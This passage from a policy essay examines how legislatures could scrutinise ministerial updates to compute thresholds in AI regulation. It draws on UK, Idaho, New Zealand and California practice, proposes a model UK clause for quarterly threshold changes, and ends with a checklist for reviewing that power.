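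MPs could also approve an instrument with conditions. For example, they could agree to lower a threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the minister first changed how developers count fine-tuning. Members would not rewrite the text themselves. Baroness Taylor of Bolton, the society's chair, argued in PoliticsHome's *Parliament needs more effective procedures for scrutiny of Statutory Instruments* that direct amendment would undermine the reason for delegating the power, and that instruments might pass back and forth between the Houses as bills do.

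These changes would need a new Act. The Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025) says that earlier ideas for sifting all instruments stalled because the Commons Procedure Committee lacked the political influence to interest either front bench. But the society suggests that an individual bill could set aside the standard procedures for the powers it grants, so an AI bill could include a sift without wider reform.

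The window of 30 sitting days would be awkward for a threshold updated every quarter. If Parliament sat for about 150 days a year, the window would last about ten weeks, so each figure would be open to challenge for most of the time it was in force.

A committee that can delay rules also needs limits. In Wisconsin, a legislative committee has blocked rules for years by repeatedly imposing "temporary" suspensions, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes*. An AI committee could do the same to a threshold by objecting to each new version. A drafter can prevent this by allowing one objection per change, after which the chambers must decide.

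### What happens if nobody acts

A time limit on the power itself forces ministers to come back to the legislature. In April 2026 MPs debated regulations that extended a power to help with energy costs by six months, as Vaz describes. Extending a power by regulations is much easier than passing a new Act, and an expiry date adds little scrutiny if members extend the power every time without asking how ministers have used it.

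If nobody extends the power, the rules can freeze. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* reports that ministers' power to change former EU law would end on the tenth anniversary of the Brexit vote, in 2026, after which many changes would need an Act. The government listed 4,351 of 6,925 such laws as unchanged. Freezing most of those laws may do little harm, but a frozen compute threshold would cover fewer of the intended models every month.

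In Idaho, the rules themselves expire, and the legislature must approve them. Adams and Frost (2024), in *Taking the REINS of the Administrative State*, studied all 1,922 packages of new or changed rules that agencies submitted from 2010 to 2019. Legislators rejected 5.2% of them in whole or in part, although Republicans held the governorship and at least three-quarters of the seats in each chamber throughout. The Australian Senate disallowed about 0.2% of instruments, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Idaho's committees usually finished their reviews 32 days into an annual session of 75 to 90 days.

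Adams used to run the state's regulatory office, so he was assessing a system he had helped to operate. The results still weaken the objection that approving every rule is impractical. Idaho's committees cover particular subjects, such as health or transport, and can reject part of a rule, which may explain why they reject more than Westminster does. Even so, between 2016 and 2018 they removed only seven pages of text, about 2% of what agencies had added.

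The older objection is that scrutiny causes delay. In 1977 the Administrative Conference of the United States argued in *Legislative Veto of Administrative Regulations* that Congress would examine few rules but delay all of them. Idaho avoids some of this delay by letting agencies adopt temporary rules before the legislature reviews them, if the governor finds a reason such as protecting public safety. Agencies used this route for 3.5% of rule packages. They would use it routinely for a threshold updated every quarter, because the legislature normally meets only in the first few months of the year.

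Idaho also shows what can go wrong when rules expire together. The legislature used to pass a bill each year to renew all existing rules. In 2019 the bill failed because the two chambers could not agree on whether a rule needed approval from both of them or only one. More than 8,000 pages of rules were due to expire on 1 July. The governor reissued the ones he wanted to keep, and Davlin (2019), a reporter for Idaho public television, wrote that legislators had tried to gain power but surrendered it to him. The governor's office, in *Idaho administrative rules republished* (2019), called the episode an opportunity to reset the state's regulations. An earlier figure should therefore replace an AI threshold that lapses, so that a quarrel about something else cannot leave the law without a number.

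New Zealand reviews some ministerial instruments together once a year. These instruments lapse unless an Act confirms them by a deadline 12 to 18 months after ministers make them. According to the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Confirmable instruments*, the yearly confirmation bill gets no debate at its first or third reading, but the Regulations Review Committee can consider each instrument's policy as well as its legality. The bill of December 2025, which the minister in charge called "perfunctory", covered 22 instruments, many of them levies on crops such as avocados and onions.

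The tobacco order was among the 22. Committee members doubted that it was a proper use of the power, but they could not agree to remove it from the bill. Labour then voted for the whole bill, because defeating it would have meant refunding levies that had nothing to do with tobacco. A yearly review works better if members can easily vote on each item separately.

The New Zealand deadline would have no effect on a threshold that changes every quarter. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislation Act 2019* (2019), an unconfirmed instrument is revoked on the deadline only "if it is still in force", and the deadline is at least a year away. MPs would be confirming four thresholds that ministers had already replaced. The yearly vote should instead be on the threshold in force at the time and on whether the minister may keep changing it. The requirement in section 127 of the Act that the explanatory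 note say when the instrument will lapse is worth copying, because it would help developers plan.

### Who helps the legislators

The Hansard Society proposes a Parliamentary Office for Statutory Instruments, whose permanent staff would serve both Houses and analyse every instrument. In its evidence to the Modernisation Committee, the Society says that the Commons has far less support for examining legislation than for examining policy or spending, and names AI among the subjects on which MPs need more help.

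Generalist staff can do a lot when a subject takes no technical training to understand. In July 2018 the Lords committee's report on an order about covert sources revealed that the police and intelligence agencies were using children as informants, and newspapers covered it widely. In March 2019 more than 430 people and organisations wrote to one of its sub-committees about regulations on sex education. Cutting an AI threshold from 8 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably attract neither letters nor headlines, even if it brought several more companies under the rules.

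A standing technical adviser would fill that gap. At the 40 hours per figure assumed earlier, several committees could share one adviser. The adviser would need a legal right to see the regulator's evidence, including confidential test results, because a minister could otherwise withhold it as too sensitive. Most people who understand the subject have worked for an AI developer or the government, so the adviser should declare past employers and any shares. None of the committees in these systems has such a post, so there is no record to judge it by. An adviser would add little if they never disagreed with the regulator in public, or if the minister never had to answer their questions.

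More time for debate would help less. In spring 2026 the House of Lords' Procedure and Privileges Committee suggested an extra day for delegated legislation, which the chair of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee welcomed. Peers already give instruments more time than MPs do, and another day of debate would not show them whether a threshold was right.

### Letting the agency recommend and the legislature enact

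In California, by contrast, an agency will recommend changes to the state's AI definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators can amend a recommended threshold as well as accept or reject it, and the agency's published advice makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

The method fails if legislators ignore the advice. A growing gap between the recommended figure and the one in the Act would show this within two or three years. California provides no evidence yet because the first review is still to come.

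A yearly Act can keep a threshold fairly accurate. If the computation needed for an ability halves every nine months, a figure that is right on 1 January is 2.5 times too high by the end of December. If legislators instead set the figure to be right in the middle of the year, it stays within a factor of about 1.6 all year. That is close enough for a first filter, provided the bill passes every year.

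New Zealand's confirmation bill shows that a legislature can create a short procedure for a routine yearly Act. A similar procedure could guarantee a vote on the agency's recommendation, with a proper debate on any amendment. In the United States, however, opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* describes laws that required Congress to approve an executive action, and Congress could attach a fast-track vote to such a requirement.

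### The case for leaving numbers to regulators and courts

The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that technical details such as thresholds should mostly stay out of the Act. It would leave them to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities", because AI changes quickly and the science of testing it is immature. It also recommends that the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, be an independent technical body and not a regulator.

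There are good reasons for this view. Regulators can hire specialists, hold confidential evidence and revise a figure without waiting for a recess to end. Legislators who cannot judge a number may respond mainly to whoever lobbies them, and the companies that want a higher threshold can afford to lobby. Courts can hold a regulator to its published reasons and obtain more information than Parliament gets, as the Wikipedia case showed.

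But courts decide whether a figure is lawful, and many imperfect figures would be lawful, like those in the Wikipedia case. Companies with a direct interest would bring most of the cases, while people worried about an unregulated model would find it harder to show that the threshold had harmed them. A figure that is updated every quarter can also be replaced before a lawsuit over it ends.

The scrutiny needed depends largely on how precisely the legislature has stated its aim. If the Act fixes the level of ability that the threshold must cover, legislators lose little by leaving the calculation to specialists. If it leaves the aim open, as the EU's does, the regulator is also choosing who should have legal duties, and knowledge about training runs can't settle that. Similarly, when ministers said that the details of minimum services during strikes were unsuitable for an Act, the Delegated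 Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, reporting on the bill, replied that Parliament was "not allergic to matters of detail" on a subject that important.

### A clause for a compute threshold

A sensible arrangement would therefore let routine updates through quickly and save the legislature's time for changes of scope. The clause below is written for the UK in plain language, and a drafter would need to tighten it.

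1. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP until the Secretary of State changes it. It counts the computation that a developer uses to train or fine-tune a model and to generate its training data.
2. Its purpose is to cover every model at least as capable as those that developers could train with 10²⁵ FLOP when this Act was passed.
3. In January, April, June and October, the regulator must publish the figure that it thinks would achieve this purpose, its evidence, and the number of developers that the figure would bind.
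4. The Secretary of State may then propose a new figure. It must be no higher than the last figure that Parliament approved, and no lower than a quarter of it. Parliament's first approved figure is 10²⁵.
5. A joint committee has ten sitting days to object. If it does not, the Secretary of State may make the regulations under the negative procedure, with at least 21 days' notice. If it does, both Houses must approve the figure first. The committee may object only once to each proposal.
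6. The Secretary of State needs the approval of both Houses, after a 60-day consultation on a draft, to set any other figure, exempt any developer or change what computation counts.
7. If the regulator certifies that models below the threshold pose an urgent danger, the Secretary of State may lower the figure at once. The change lapses after 28 sitting days unless both Houses approve it.
8. Each December the Secretary of State must ask both Houses to approve the figure in force. If they have not done so by the end of March, nobody may use paragraph 4. If they have not done so by the end of September, the threshold returns to the last approved figure.
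9. If a figure lapses or either House annuls it, the figure that it replaced applies from that day.
10. The regulator must give the committee's technical adviser all its evidence, including confidential test results.

With the quarterly figures used earlier, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁴ over the year, staying above the lower limit of 2.5 × 10²⁴. If Parliament approved 4 × 10²⁴ in December, the next year's range would run from 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴. A minister could not release developers by raising the threshold in small steps, because the upper limit is the last figure Parliament approved. Faster progress would bring the threshold back to Parliament sooner. If the computation needed halved every six months, the threshold would reach its lower limit at the end of the year. If it halved every five months, the threshold would reach that limit after ten months.

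Ten sitting days and 21 days' notice together take five or six weeks outside a recess, by which time the figure would be about a tenth too high. The third proposal comes in June because one made in mid-July would wait until September. The regulator decides what is urgent, rather than the minister, because ministers used their power to declare urgency too freely during the pandemic. The government controls the Commons timetable and under paragraph 8 would lose its power to update if it delayed, so it would have a strong reason to arrange the vote.

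The weakest part is paragraph 2. Comparing a new model with what developers could train years earlier requires stable tests, but tests become less useful as models improve. The regulator would have to replace them periodically, and changing a test can alter the law's scope as much as changing a numerical threshold. A careful drafter would put new tests through the slower process in paragraph 6.

Other legislatures would need different wording. The US Congress would risk a challenge under *Chadha* if it let a committee force a vote of approval in this way, and it would also have to exempt later figures from the ban on "substantially the same" rules. In Australia, the two 15-day periods would have to be much shorter for resets within the range.

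### Checking the power after a year

Most of the evidence on whether the threshold is being scrutinised is in published documents. A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, four figures that nobody changed might all have been right, but this is less likely if nobody asked a question about them either.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator publish its advice before each proposal? | Dates on the advice and the proposal | The advice came out afterwards, or repeated last quarter's text |
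| Did anyone with technical knowledge test the figure? | The adviser's notes and the committee's letters | Every question was about drafting |
| Who sent evidence? | The committee's published submissions | Only companies near the threshold wrote in |
| Did an objection change anything? | The proposed and final figures, and the reasons for each | Only the explanations ever changed |
| Did scrutiny finish in time? | The official log of each instrument | Members were still considering a figure when its replacement arrived |
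| Who joined or left the list of regulated developers? | The regulator's counts before and after each change | The total moved and nobody explained why |
| Were there other ways round the threshold? | Exemptions, urgent changes, guidance and decisions about single models | Ministers or officials made more decisions there than through the threshold |
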